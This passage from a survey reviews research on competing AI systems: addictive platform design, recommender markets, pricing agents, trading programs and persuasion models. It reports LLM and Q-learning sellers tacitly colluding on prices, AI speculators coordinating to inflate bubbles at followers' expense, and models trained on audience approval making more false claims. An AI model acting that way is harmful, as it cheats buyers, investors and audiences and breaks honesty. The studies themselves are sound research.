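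Rewording a prompt is an easy test because the resulting errors scatter around the target, whereas companies' commercial interests may all bias their systems in the same direction. Prompts for distinct characters, such as a utilitarian or a legal analyst, gave similar results, but none of these characters had a commercial goal.

The paper also reports simulations of small markets in which the user picks one of up to six systems. Even in the worst equilibrium, her utility never fell below the guaranteed level, though it sometimes only just reached it. Going from one system to two usually brought a significant gain.

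### Rivalry for a person's time

An adviser in these models can only disclose or withhold information, but a platform can also change the product. In the model of Ichihashi and Kim (2022), in *Addictive Platforms*, each platform chooses how addictive to make its service. A more *addictive* service is one that gives people less benefit from joining but makes each additional minute on it more rewarding. One of their example formulas for the benefit of spending time a on a service with addictiveness d is

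benefit = 1 − e^(−(a − d))

The services are free, and platforms earn money in proportion to the time people spend on them. A person sees how addictive each service is, decides which to join, and then divides limited time among them. The first d units of time only bring the person back to zero, much as a habitual user needs a certain amount just to feel normal.

Competition pushes addictiveness in both directions. A person with several services loses little by refusing one of them, so each platform has to remain worth joining. But once she has joined, the more addictive service takes time from the others. Solving a case that Ichihashi and Kim plot, in which each unit of time also costs the person 0.5, shows how the balance depends on how much time she has:

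| Time available | Platforms | Addictiveness | Person's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | one | 0 | 0.151 |
| 0.6 | two | 0.070 | 0.112 |
| 1.0 | one | 0.307 | 0 |
| 1.0 | two | 0.163 | 0.072 |

If a person has 0.6 units of time, a lone platform gets all of it without being addictive, so it has no reason to make its service worse. Two platforms each try to take the other's share, and they raise addictiveness until she would be just as well off dropping either one. The second platform therefore adds no net benefit for her. If neither were addictive, her net benefit from the two would be 0.218.

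With 1.0 units of time, the person would not spend all of it on a harmless service. A lone platform therefore increases addictiveness until joining is barely worthwhile for her. A second platform limits this because it gives her an alternative. In this example, she is better off with two platforms than one if she has more than about 0.81 units of time.

Ichihashi and Kim compare competing platforms with the same platforms acting as one company. Competition harms people when their time is scarce enough and benefits them when it is plentiful. For any fixed amount of time, competition also becomes harmful once there are enough platforms, provided the first moments on a harmless service are valuable enough.

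These results assume that addictiveness costs nothing to produce, and that a lone platform adds none when it has nothing to gain from it. If addictiveness is costly, the second assumption is unnecessary. When the cost is high enough, competition is harmful however much time people have. The platforms would then also earn more if they all agreed to limit addictiveness, because they are spending money to take the same hours from each other.

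A platform can also react to a rival's addictiveness by changing how many advertisements it shows. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with invented numbers for Instagram. A moderately interested user opens the app on 60 per cent of days and a very interested one on 90 per cent. Instagram can earn steadily from a moderately interested user, or give up some revenue at first to make that user very interested.

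| Rivals' feeds | Value of keeping interest moderate | Value of raising interest first |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.4 | 12.1 |
| More addictive | 9.4 | 10.7 |

The values are Instagram's total revenue, with future revenue discounted. When rivals become more addictive, a user who skips a day is only half as likely to return the next day. Even a brief loss of attention then costs Instagram more revenue, so it switches to raising interest. It earns less, but the user now opens it on more than 80 per cent of days.

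Calvano and colleagues describe this as a rival's addictive content leading Instagram to show fewer ads. In the example, Instagram gives up revenue only in the first session. Afterwards it earns as much per visit as it did before, from a user whom the paper calls addicted, so competition benefits the user less than the reduction in ads suggests. The result also depends on the two strategies having been almost equally profitable to begin with. Still, the example shows that one company's design can change another's without either observing the other, because Instagram only needs to notice that absent users are slower to come back.

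### Is attention a commons?

Belgroun, Michel and Gandon (2025) argue in *No Such Thing as Free Brain Time* that digital platforms overuse human attention the way farmers tend to overgraze a shared pasture, where each farmer gains from an extra cow but all of them bear the damage. Economists define a commons as a resource where one party's use leaves less for others and nobody can keep users out. Attention clearly has the first property. On the second, Belgroun and colleagues concede that people can in theory keep others out by choosing what to focus on, but argue that notifications and similar tricks capture attention against people's will.

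The comparison holds only if each platform ignores losses that fall on others. Three groups can lose when a platform takes another hour of a user's time. Rival platforms lose revenue, which the platform has every reason to ignore. The user loses sleep or a better use of the hour, which the platform has reason to consider only if she might leave. The app may also harm people who have never opened it, for example by spreading disinformation before an election.

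Belgroun and colleagues count harm to users' health and self-control as an externality, along with political harm and inequality, but they define an externality as something that falls on a third party. A user's lost sleep fits that definition poorly if she knew what she was choosing, and much better if the design overrode her choice. Damage to an election fits it in either case, but it would also arise with a single platform, so it is not evidence that rivalry leads platforms to overuse attention.

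People also differ from a pasture in that they can refuse to join a platform. Ichihashi and Kim point out that this changes the usual prediction. A single owner would not overgraze a pasture, but a single platform may be more addictive than competing ones. In their model, this happens when people have plenty of time.

Setting a personal time limit does not solve the problem in the model. If everyone's time fell from 1.0 to 0.6 units in the two-platform example, each person's net benefit would rise from 0.072 to 0.112, because the platforms would become less addictive. But one person among millions has no effect on the design. She would lose some of her time on the apps and face the same addictiveness, so nobody chooses to cut back alone. Because users share the same app design, improving it takes collective action.

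A limit on the time spent on each platform can remove the incentive to take time from rivals, but a limit on total time never does. With 1.0 units of time and a limit of 0.5 per platform, neither platform could gain from addictiveness, and the person's net benefit would rise to 0.287. To set the limit correctly, a regulator would need to know how people would use harmless versions of the apps.

Belgroun and colleagues instead propose a Pigouvian tax, a tax meant to make companies pay for the harm they cause others. In Ichihashi and Kim's basic model, taxing a fixed share of the revenue from each hour of use would not change platforms' behavior, because a platform that keeps half the revenue still wants as many hours as possible. The tax would reduce addictiveness only if making a platform more addictive cost money, because it would then lower the return on that spending.

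### Services that learn from their users

Rivalry can fail to protect users even when no platform is addictive. *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab, 2022) models two platforms that each choose a learning algorithm to attract as many users as possible. Users then pick a platform and stay there. The quality of a platform's recommendations depends on its algorithm and on how many users supply it with data.

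Suppose 1,000 users choose between platforms, and each platform learns only from its own users. The best algorithm is worth 10 to each user if all of them use it, but only 6 to someone who uses it alone. A platform that has all the users can keep them with an algorithm worth 7, because anyone who left for a rival with the best algorithm would get only 6. They would all gain if they moved together. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that markets of this kind have equilibria at every level of quality from the best a user could get alone to the best all the users could get together, which in this example is from 6 to 10.

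If platforms share data as a remedy, both experiment too little. A recommender has to try uncertain options to learn which are good, and the users who receive them risk getting bad ones. With shared data, each user would prefer a platform that leaves the experimenting to the other one. In some cases, every equilibrium in which both platforms choose the same algorithm falls short of the best possible quality.

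In either arrangement, users never do worse than a lone user with the best algorithm would, at least when the platforms' choices are symmetric. Competition therefore sets a minimum, but it may be far below what the data of a large population could provide. The model has no manipulation or hidden information, so users end up with this minimum only because they can't coordinate a move to another platform.

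### Checking what platforms claim

People seldom know in advance how good a platform's recommendations are. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation*, let them learn from experience. Each person has a software agent that asks several platforms for a recommendation and compares what they claim. An item has a true value r between 0 and 1, and the platform reports

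claim = r + λ(1 − r)

where λ is 0 for an honest platform and 1 for a platform that describes everything as perfect. If agents take claims at face value, it is an equilibrium for every platform to claim 1, because a more modest platform would only lose customers. The agent then has to choose at random, and the person gets an average item even if one platform has an excellent one. Whether real AI systems exaggerate like this when they compete is a question for experiments.

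The remedy is for the agent to keep a record. After the person has used an item, the agent compares its value with the claim and updates a correction for that platform:

new correction = old correction + η × (claim − true value − old correction)

The agent subtracts this correction from the platform's next claim. The number η sets how fast the agent learns. If η is 1, a platform that claims 1 for items worth 0.6 gets a score of 0.6 from the second purchase onwards. The platform still overstates the value of its items, but the agent can again tell it apart from better platforms.

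Zheng and colleagues prove that exaggeration then costs the person, on average per choice, at most

nΨ/T + δ/(2ν)

Here n is the number of platforms, T is the number of choices, and Ψ measures how hard it is to learn about one platform. δ is the range over which a platform's exaggeration varies, and ν is the amount of randomness in the agent's choices. At the paper's usual setting of ν = 0.1, the second term is 5δ. The loss can't exceed 1, so the guarantee adds no information once δ is 0.2 or more. It protects people from a platform that always exaggerates by about the same amount, but not from one that builds up a good record and then abuses it.

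The first term grows with the number of platforms, since the agent must learn about each one. Suppose a person's old platform offers items worth 0.5, one newcomer offers items worth 1, and the other 18 offer items worth nothing, but all 20 claim their items are worth 1. Over the first ten choices, the person averages at most 0.15 per choice, less than the 0.5 they would have got by staying with the old platform. Each agent keeps its own record, so a million other users do not speed up its learning. Pooling the records might help, but the same platform can suit one person and not another.

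In simulations with synthetic data, at every market size from 2 to 32, people who compared platforms without checking claims did worse on average than people who stayed with their original platform. With checking, they eventually gained 0.048 on average, though about a third still lost. In markets built from Amazon product data, checking also reduced the damage from exaggeration. But the products differed less in value, so even with accurate claims, the randomness in the agents' choices outweighed the benefit of a wider selection. The final result was statistically indistinguishable from staying with the original platform.

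### Informed users, diverse aims and free exit

The favourable results require users who know, or can learn, what each system does, but information alone does not protect them. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, the user knows exactly how addictive every service is and can still be worse off with two services than with one. Because she can refuse a service that would make her life worse, the platforms keep addictiveness just below the level at which she would refuse.

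A deeper difference is in the systems' objectives. Collina and colleagues imagine medical AI systems that are all meant to help patients recover, but each of which is also biased towards its sponsor's drugs. These biases cancel out, because a sale for one company is a lost sale for another. But if every sponsor also profited when doctors prescribed any drug rather than none, that shared bias would not cancel. If it is worth b to each sponsor, ε is at least b/2 however many systems the doctor consults, and the guarantee allows a loss of b. Feeds optimised only for viewing time on their own apps are a more extreme case, because no weighted sum of their objectives puts any value on the user's sleep.

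The models also differ in what leaving a platform achieves. In Jagadeesan and colleagues' market, a user who chose badly could freely have chosen another platform, but would not have brought other people's data along. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, people can freely drop any platform, and the harm comes from using several at once. If people could join only one, platforms would have to compete on the benefit of joining, and people would choose one with no addictiveness. That case resembles a user who tests several AI advisers and then signs up with the best. Someone who keeps six feeds on one phone has much less power over any of them. How much power they have depends on where their time goes when one feed disappears, which field studies have measured.

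## Simulated markets: pricing and trading agents that coordinate without agreeing

Game theory shows that patient sellers can sustain a high price, but it can't show whether a particular pricing program would arrive at one. Researchers therefore test working pricing programs in simulated markets, where a formula determines what customers buy.

### The price game and the forced price cut

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) set the pattern for most of this work in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two sellers of similar products set their prices at the same moment, see the result and repeat this many times. Unlike the bakers' customers, buyers don't all go to the cheaper seller. With prices p₁ and p₂, the first seller's share of potential buyers is

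q₁ = e^(8 − 4p₁) / (e^(8 − 4p₁) + e^(8 − 4p₂) + 1)

The 1 in the denominator stands for people who buy from neither seller, and each item costs 1 to make. If the game is played once, the Nash equilibrium price is 1.47 and each seller earns 0.223 per potential buyer. A monopolist that owned both products would charge 1.93 and earn 0.337 on each. A profit index places any other outcome on this scale:

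Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 at the competitive level and 1 at the monopoly level. If both sellers charge 1.93, one of them can drop to about 1.66 and earn 0.412 for one period, a gain of 0.074. But it loses 0.115 for each period back at the competitive price, so even a brief punishment makes the price cut unprofitable.

Each seller uses its own Q-learner to set its price. The program takes both sellers' previous prices into account, so it can learn one response to a rival that kept its price and another to a rival that cut it. The programs experiment often at first and then less and less.

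Calvano and colleagues' programs consistently learned to set prices above the competitive level without communicating. The result held with unequal costs or demand, a different number of sellers, or added uncertainty. Tran and Yu (2026) reran the game in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* and measured a profit index of 0.86.

High prices alone don't show that the programs are deterring each other from undercutting. To test for that, Calvano and colleagues waited until learning had finished and then forced one program to undercut for a single period. The other temporarily cut its prices too, and then both gradually returned to the high price.

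Tran and Yu made this test more precise by copying a running market, forcing the cut in only one copy and giving both the same random draws. If both sellers charge 1.81 and one is forced down to 1.63, a rival that charges 1.63 in the next period has matched the cut in full, a response of 1. Even a seller that only maximizes its current profit follows 29 to 44 per cent of a rival's cut. The Q-learners responded with 1.3 times the cut, and the seller forced to undercut lost money as a result.

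### High prices without threats

Pricing programs can also end up at high prices because they have not finished learning. Suppose two shops can each charge a high or a low price. They earn 10 each if both charge the high price and 5 each if both charge the low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 12 and the other earns 2. Each shop's program keeps one estimate of earnings for each price and has no record of what the rival charged, so it can't punish the rival for undercutting.

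Suppose both shops have been charging the low price, which they now value at 5. Chance experiments then move both to the high price, where they each earn 10. A shop that tries the low price again earns 12, but with a learning rate of 0.1, its estimate for the low price rises only from 5 to 5.7, so it goes back to the high price. It needs 12 such experiments before the low price looks better. If the program stops experimenting before then, the price stays high permanently.

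Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) analyse this kind of process in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* and call it *spontaneous coupling*. The two programs' estimates become linked because each program's profit depends on what both are doing at the time, and the resulting bias is self-confirming.

The forced price cut rules out this explanation for programs that can't react to a rival, but it may not rule it out for programs that can. *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (2024) describes an analysis in which simultaneous experimentation and slow learning produce both high prices and punishment patterns, and neither causes the other. A program could therefore punish price cuts even if the punishment isn't what keeps prices high.

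Undercutting is unprofitable for a seller if the threat of retaliation keeps the price high. But if the price is high because of a learning error, a seller with better software could undercut its rivals and keep the profit.

Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, examine one such error. In their model, a seller estimates from past sales how demand depends on price. An *informed* seller includes its rivals' prices in the estimate, and an *oblivious* one leaves them out. In their example with two sellers, the first one's demand is

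demand = 2.5 − p₁ + 0.4p₂ + noise

An oblivious seller can misjudge demand if its price and its rival's happen to move together. When both rise by 1, it loses 1 unit of demand because of its own price and gains 0.4 because of its rival's. It measures a loss of only 0.6, underestimates how much its own price reduces demand, and raises its price. If the two prices always moved together, it would estimate demand as 2.5 − 0.6p and charge 2.08, the price a cartel would choose. If each seller varied its price independently and often enough, it would find the true effect of its own price, and both would end up at the competitive price of 1.56.

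When sellers experiment as much as is usually recommended for a seller on its own, the outcome depends on luck. Wu and Zeevi show three runs of the same market that end near the competitive price, near the cartel price and between the two. Sellers that keep experimenting reach the competitive price, but the experiments permanently reduce their revenue.

Ignoring rivals is also a poor strategy. An informed seller earns the competitive revenue whatever the other seller does, and an oblivious seller earns less. In the only strict equilibrium, every seller is informed and prices are competitive. High prices caused by ignoring rivals should therefore disappear as firms improve their software. But Wu and Zeevi's sellers maximize only immediate revenue, so the result doesn't cover programs that would give up some of it to punish a rival.

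Many learning programs never reach high prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven standard learning programs in every combination, in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. After 10 million periods, 20 of the 21 pairings that excluded a method called UCB had competitive prices. When two UCB programs were paired, prices stayed close to the highest allowed. UCB favours options whose value is still uncertain, and its published guarantees assume an environment that does not adapt to it.

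### Language models as price setters

A large language model is a more plausible pricing manager than a Q-learner because it needs no practice in a particular market. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024, since updated) was the first paper to test language models in this role. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeats the experiment and describes the design in detail.

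The market is Calvano and colleagues' game with two sellers, each run by its own copy of GPT-4. In each of 300 periods, each copy receives its unit cost, a price ceiling, the last 100 periods of results and its own notes from the previous period. It then gives its reasoning, updates its notes and sets a price. It isn't given the demand formula and can communicate with the other seller only through prices.

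Fish and colleagues compared two instructions, with 21 runs of each. Both told the model to maximize long-run profit. The first added that it should avoid actions that undermine profitability. The second encouraged exploration, including aggressive pricing, and noted that a seller sells more by pricing below its competitor. Over the last 50 periods, both produced prices above the competitive level, but prices were much higher under the first instruction, with many runs close to monopoly profit and some prices above the monopoly level. Models given the first instruction also had the information that lower prices sell more, so the wording of the second changed what they focused on without teaching them anything new.

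The models may have kept prices high to avoid price wars. Their notes often mention price wars, usually as something to avoid, and more often under the first instruction. To test whether such notes affect prices, Fish and colleagues rewound finished runs, replaced a model's notes with text expressing concern about a price war, and had the model choose again. It chose a higher price. A statistical analysis also found that the models tended to raise or lower their prices after their rival did.

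In Garra's cheaper replication with DeepSeek-V3.1, the wording of the instruction had the same effect, but prices were lower. Under the first instruction, 76 per cent of runs ended above the competitive price and about 5 per cent ended above the monopoly price. Under the second, the average price was slightly below the competitive price.

Tran and Yu doubt that notes and price correlations can establish punishment. Sellers that only maximize current profit also follow each other's prices. A model's written reasoning may not drive its choices, and most models that wrote about price wars never started one. When Tran and Yu forced price cuts, only one of nine untrained language models punished them. That model, GPT-5.2 tested with Fish and colleagues' set-up, matched the cuts almost exactly, but only two of its eight sessions looked like a cartel.

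Some of the others set high prices simply because they tended to choose certain numbers. Equilibrium behaviour should not depend on whether prices are in dollars or dimes. But when Tran and Yu multiplied all amounts by ten, the average price of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, went from far above the monopoly level to almost exactly that level. An observer who had seen only the second market could have mistaken the model's pricing for that of a cartel.

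Tran and Yu also trained a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, by reinforcement learning against different rivals. Against copies of itself, it learned to charge cost plus half a unit, close to the competitive price, and to ignore the other seller. Against a program that copied its last price, it learned to keep its price at the monopoly level, because the program matched every cut one period later. Against a program that kept undercutting, it learned to match the cuts.

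They then paired the last two models with copies of themselves. Both pairs earned almost the full monopoly profit, with an index of 0.96. In the pair trained against the copying program, either seller could have gained by undercutting the other, because the other would not have reacted. In the pair trained against the undercutter, a large price cut lost money, but only in four of nine training runs, and cuts of up to 5 per cent were still profitable. An observer who saw only prices and profits could not tell the two pairs apart.

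### Different aims, data and models

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, defend measuring prices alone, arguing that customers pay the same high price whatever caused it. This is a good reason to watch prices, but choosing a remedy requires knowing the cause. Fixing a model's confusion about units would not stop a cartel, and a firm whose model is confused has its own reasons to fix the problem.

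They mainly tested whether high prices survive when sellers differ, as sellers do in most real markets. Using versions of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, they varied one thing at a time. A *patient* seller is told to maximize profit over a long horizon, and a *myopic* one over a short horizon.

| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
| One patient, one myopic | 10% |
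| Two myopic models | about 0% |
| One with full access to price data, one with less | 7% |
| Patient model and a Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| Patient model and a Q-learner that has stopped learning | 2% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |
| Larger and smaller patient model | 21% |

A seller with a short horizon gains little from future cooperation, and one that can't see its rival's prices can't reliably tell when to retaliate. Keppo and colleagues therefore suggest restricting data-sharing between competitors. A difference in size between the models had almost no effect on the final price. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

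Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, mixed models from four companies in a market with four sellers. All the models had the same instructions and information, and each came from its company's cheapest tier with reasoning at the lowest setting. Lee ran every mixture 20 times for 200 periods. Four copies of Anthropic's Claude captured 79 per cent of the possible gain from moving from competition to monopoly, compared with 72 per cent for four of Google's Gemini and 24 per cent for four of DeepSeek. Four copies of OpenAI's GPT captured none of it, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove buyers away.

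On average, mixed markets were no more competitive than uniform ones. Adding Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, tended to raise profits, while adding Claude, which cut its prices when rivals cut theirs, tended to lower them. Only the market with one seller from each company was significantly less collusive than the average uniform market. Two GPT sellers out of four were enough to stop any market from settling.

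In mixed markets, Gemini raised prices, but DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini, and then GPT. The other models priced a few cents below Gemini and took some of its customers. Once the market had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut only about one time in five. A regulator that fined whichever seller first raised the price would therefore often fine one that had gained less than some of its rivals.

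Keppo and colleagues conclude that diversity breaks up coordination, while Lee concludes that diversity alone does not. Much of this disagreement comes from the kind of diversity they tested. Keppo and colleagues varied the sellers' patience and data, which changes what a seller can gain or detect, while Lee varied the supplier of the model, which leaves the task the same. The closest Keppo and colleagues come to Lee's experiment is their comparison of large and small models, and on that their findings agree with Lee's.

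The two studies differ more seriously on how the number of sellers affects coordination. Four patient models raised prices by only 11 per cent in Keppo and colleagues' market, while Lee's four Claude sellers came close to monopoly profit in a market where the monopoly price is 54 per cent above the competitive one. Lee's DeepSeek sellers also coordinated much less than Claude or Gemini, so the fragility that Keppo and colleagues found may be partly specific to DeepSeek models.

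How a firm connects a model to its shop can matter as much as which model it chooses. In one of Bichler and colleagues' arrangements, the model sees the full list of past prices and names one price every period. Two such models kept prices high even in a market where the cheapest seller gets all the customers. In another arrangement, the model receives a summary of past results every 25 periods and replies with probabilities for different prices, which the software uses to draw each price. Two models connected this way moved towards the competitive price, because failed attempts at high prices lowered the probability of trying them again.

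Mixing arrangements produced a cycle that Bichler and colleagues call anchor-and-harvest. One seller holds a high price and the other learns to sell just below it. Occasionally the first seller cuts its price to win some sales, then raises it again. Prices never settle, but both sellers can keep them well above cost.

A platform's recommender can push sellers toward higher prices or toward competitive ones. Xu, Lee and Tan (2023), in *Algorithmic Collusion or Competition*, simulated Q-learning sellers on a platform whose software decides which products each shopper sees, with shopper behaviour estimated from real data. Recommendations that maximized the platform's revenue raised prices above those under random display, while recommendations that maximized the shoppers' benefit led to competitive prices. Showing more products sometimes left shoppers worse off, because expensive products that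 a short list would have left out still got some sales from a long one. The recommender affected the sellers' programs indirectly, by changing which prices earned them money.

### One human seller among programs

Some sellers will keep setting prices by hand. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025) study this case mathematically in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*. N sellers offer the same product, which costs them nothing to supply, and in each round the cheapest one sells to everybody at a price between 0 and 1. All of them start with programs whose strategies form a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, and such an equilibrium can keep the price at 1. One seller then replaces its program with a person who follows any no-regret strategy, meaning one that in the long run earns on average at least as much as the best fixed price would have.

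If that seller was earning no more than the median, the average price afterwards is at most

(ln N + 1) / N

This is 0.52 with five sellers, 0.33 with ten and 0.06 with a hundred. A person who adapts sensibly earns a certain share of the money in the market, however many rivals there are. In a large market, most sellers earned only a small share to begin with, so if prices stayed high after a person replaced a program, the person would earn more than the program had. In that case, the original strategies could not have been an equilibrium.

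With M people, the limit is M / e^(M − 1) regardless of what they were earning before. That is 0.74 for two people and 0.09 for five. The bound for one person is weak in small markets (0.85 with two sellers), so it doesn't conflict with Bichler and colleagues, whose language models kept prices high against simple undercutting rules. The result also doesn't hold if the remaining programs can detect which seller is human and adapt to that seller.

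It also assumes that a person setting prices behaves like a no-regret learner. In laboratory experiments that Collina and colleagues cite, prices are higher when more sellers use algorithms, although in one experiment prices are lower in mixed markets than among humans alone because humans and algorithms struggle to coordinate.

### Speculators that hold back

Financial traders can coordinate too, by trading less than they would if they competed. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates speculators who have private information about what an asset is worth. Other investors, called noise traders, buy and sell for unrelated reasons. A market maker sees only the total of all orders and raises the price when that total is high, because some of the buyers may know the asset is worth more. A speculator who buys a lot therefore raises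 the price for itself and every other speculator.

Tran and Yu use a simple version with two speculators. Suppose the asset is worth 1 more than the market expects. If random orders cancel out, the results are as follows:

| Orders | Price rise | Profits |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive: 0.71 each | 0.67 | 0.236 each |
| Cartel: 0.53 each | 0.50 | 0.265 each |
| One holds back at 0.53, the other orders 0.80 | 0.625 | 0.199 and 0.298 |

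The speculators are in the same position as the two bakers, except that they can't see each other's orders. They see only the price, which also depends on the noise traders.

Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with Q-learners and found profits above the competitive level. Goldstein (2026), one of the three, explains in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that this happens when noise is low or high, but not in between. When noise is low, an unusually large price movement is a sign that someone has traded too aggressively. The programs learn to hold back because crossing a certain price sets off a spell of aggressive trading by the others.

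When there is a lot of noise, no such threat can work, because the price reveals too little about what any speculator did. The programs instead hold back because of how they learn. A random price movement changes a trader's profit in proportion to the size of its order, so large orders have the most erratic results. If large orders do badly by chance, the program lowers its estimate of their profit and stops placing them, so the estimate never recovers. If they do well by chance, the program keeps placing them and soon corrects the mistake. Over time, this leaves the program placing small orders. The researchers call this "artificial stupidity".

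Tran and Yu's forced deviations confirm this account. Their Q-learners closed 86 per cent of the gap between competitive and cartel trading, but when Tran and Yu forced one to trade more, the other did not react, and the extra trading was profitable. Learners that ignored the future, and so could not have been deterred by later punishment, traded even less. In a market with much less noise, the other learner did react, but too weakly to make the extra trading unprofitable.

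In either case the rest of the market suffers, because prices reflect less of what the speculators know and trading becomes more expensive. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that agents built on the same model or trained on similar data may share their errors, a monoculture risk that arises without anyone's strategy. More elaborate learners don't always benefit from trading alongside each other, though. Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025), in *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, found that traders using deep reinforcement learning fell short of a fully informed trader's results when many of them were active.

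### Several speculators and one crowd of followers

*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, a newer study by the same three economists, gives the speculators the ability to plan. The programs in the first study only react to past results, while the new ones also estimate how a trade today will change the market tomorrow. The market now includes *positive-feedback investors*, who buy because the price has been rising and sell because it has been falling. Dou (2026) summarizes the study.

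An invented example shows how the scheme earns money. An asset trading at 100 is now worth 101, and only two AI speculators know it. The price rises by 1 for every unit investors hold, and each speculator can hold one unit.

1. Both speculators buy, and the price reaches 102, which is already more than the asset is worth.
2. The followers see a rise of 2. They buy two units for every 1 that the price has gone up, so they buy four.
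3. The speculators sell at the same time. The followers' four units hold the price at 104, and each speculator makes a profit of 2.
4. The news becomes public and the price falls to 101. The followers lose 3 on each unit, or 12 in all. The speculators have received 4 of this, and the dealers who supplied the other units have the rest.

One speculator acting alone would have pushed the price only to 101, attracted two units of buying and made a profit of 1. Each speculator earns twice as much because the other is influencing the same followers. If the followers bought only one unit for each 1 of price rise, the speculators would sell at 102 and make nothing. This fits the simulations, in which the destabilizing strategies appear when feedback trading is strong.

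The programs face two problems that an ordinary cartel does not. Once the price is far above the asset's value, each speculator has an incentive to sell first. And if one holds back at the start, no large bubble forms, so there is little way to punish it. Dou reports that the programs nevertheless learned to coordinate without communicating, using a combination of rules that respond when the price crosses certain levels. They also did the reverse, pushing the price too low and then buying back.

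Here several optimizers steer the same people, and those people's reactions to prices connect them. The speculators profit from the followers, whose buying makes the price swing further than the news justified. Each speculator's trades would look ordinary in isolation, since it buys on good news and sells after a rise. A supervisor would have to compare the timing of all the speculators' trades with the followers' to notice the pattern.

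The scheme depends on followers continuing to chase prices. People who had lost money in several such swings might stop, leaving the speculators less to gain. But language models trading on someone's behalf may be no more cautious. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found much more reasoning about momentum in what AI traders wrote during simulated bubbles than at other times. Many of the traders recognized that the asset was overpriced and bought anyway, expecting to get out in time. Another language model, DeepSeek, classified these explanations.

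### Entry, changing demand and human review

Goldstein argues that such experiments carry over well to real markets because an algorithm, unlike a human volunteer, doesn't behave differently just because it is in a laboratory. That is fair, but a learning algorithm's behaviour also depends on its surroundings, and simulated markets are unusually calm.

In most of these simulated markets, no new seller arrives. Garra tested an entrant that charged random prices, and this entrant lowered prices more than anything else he tried, to below the competitive benchmark for that market. A warning in the instructions reduced the problem but did not eliminate it, while expected damages that grew with the overcharge brought prices close to the competitive level. However, a real entrant would choose its prices more carefully and might well use the same pricing software as the other sellers.

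Demand and costs also stay the same, apart from random variation around a fixed average. When neither of Bichler and colleagues' standard learners used information about its rival's price, they typically needed 600,000 periods to settle. At one price change an hour, that is 68 years, during which any real shop's customers and costs would change many times. Firms could train such programs in advance on simulated or past data. Banchio and Mantegazza suspect that this would make spontaneous coupling less likely, because the programs would no longer be learning from each other's mistakes as they went. Fish and colleagues' language-model sellers reached high prices much sooner, within 300 periods.

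The simulations also leave out human review. Bichler and colleagues mention commercial designs in which an AI agent proposes a price change and an employee approves it. An employee would probably reject the prices of Lee's GPT sellers, which drove customers away. But nobody at the firm has a reason to change a steady price that earns healthy profits, so review may catch only the errors that hurt sellers and miss those that hurt buyers. Among German petrol stations, margins rose after two local rivals had both adopted pricing software, but not after only one had. This suggests that coordination can survive in a market with real managers and changing costs.

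## Experiments in which AI systems compete for an audience or a customer

Sellers, politicians and people who post on social media compete partly through words, and language models now write for all three groups. Researchers have begun to test what happens when models write competing messages for the same audience, though in most of the experiments the audience is also an AI system.

### Training on an audience's approval

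El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. The models turned Amazon product descriptions into sales pitches, candidates' biographies into campaign statements, and news articles into social media posts. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini plays an audience of 20 personas, each with a biography. Each persona reads two messages about the same product, candidate or event, writes down its thoughts and picks one message.

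El and Zou compared two training methods. In *rejection fine-tuning*, the model writes two drafts, and training makes it more likely to write drafts like the one most of the audience preferred. A vote doesn't show which part of a draft worked, so the second method, *text feedback*, also trains the model to predict what each persona thought:

loss = −log P(winning draft | product) − Σ log P(thought i | product, both drafts)

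The first term alone is rejection fine-tuning. Each trained model then competed against its untrained version on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles per task, and GPT-4o checked the messages for harmful content. The results for text feedback were as follows, where a gain of 5 points means winning 55 per cent of the comparisons:

| Task | Model | Gain (points) | False claims, before → after | Other harm, before → after |
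|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% | not measured |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% | not measured |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% | populism 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% | populism 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% | unsafe advice 1.6% → 1.9% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% | unsafe advice 1.0% → 1.4% |

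Rejection fine-tuning produced slightly smaller average gains than text feedback and a similar pattern of harm. Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which decreased with both methods. The false claims were typically small. For example, when a product description did not say what a watch case was made of, the model trained with text feedback said it was silicone.

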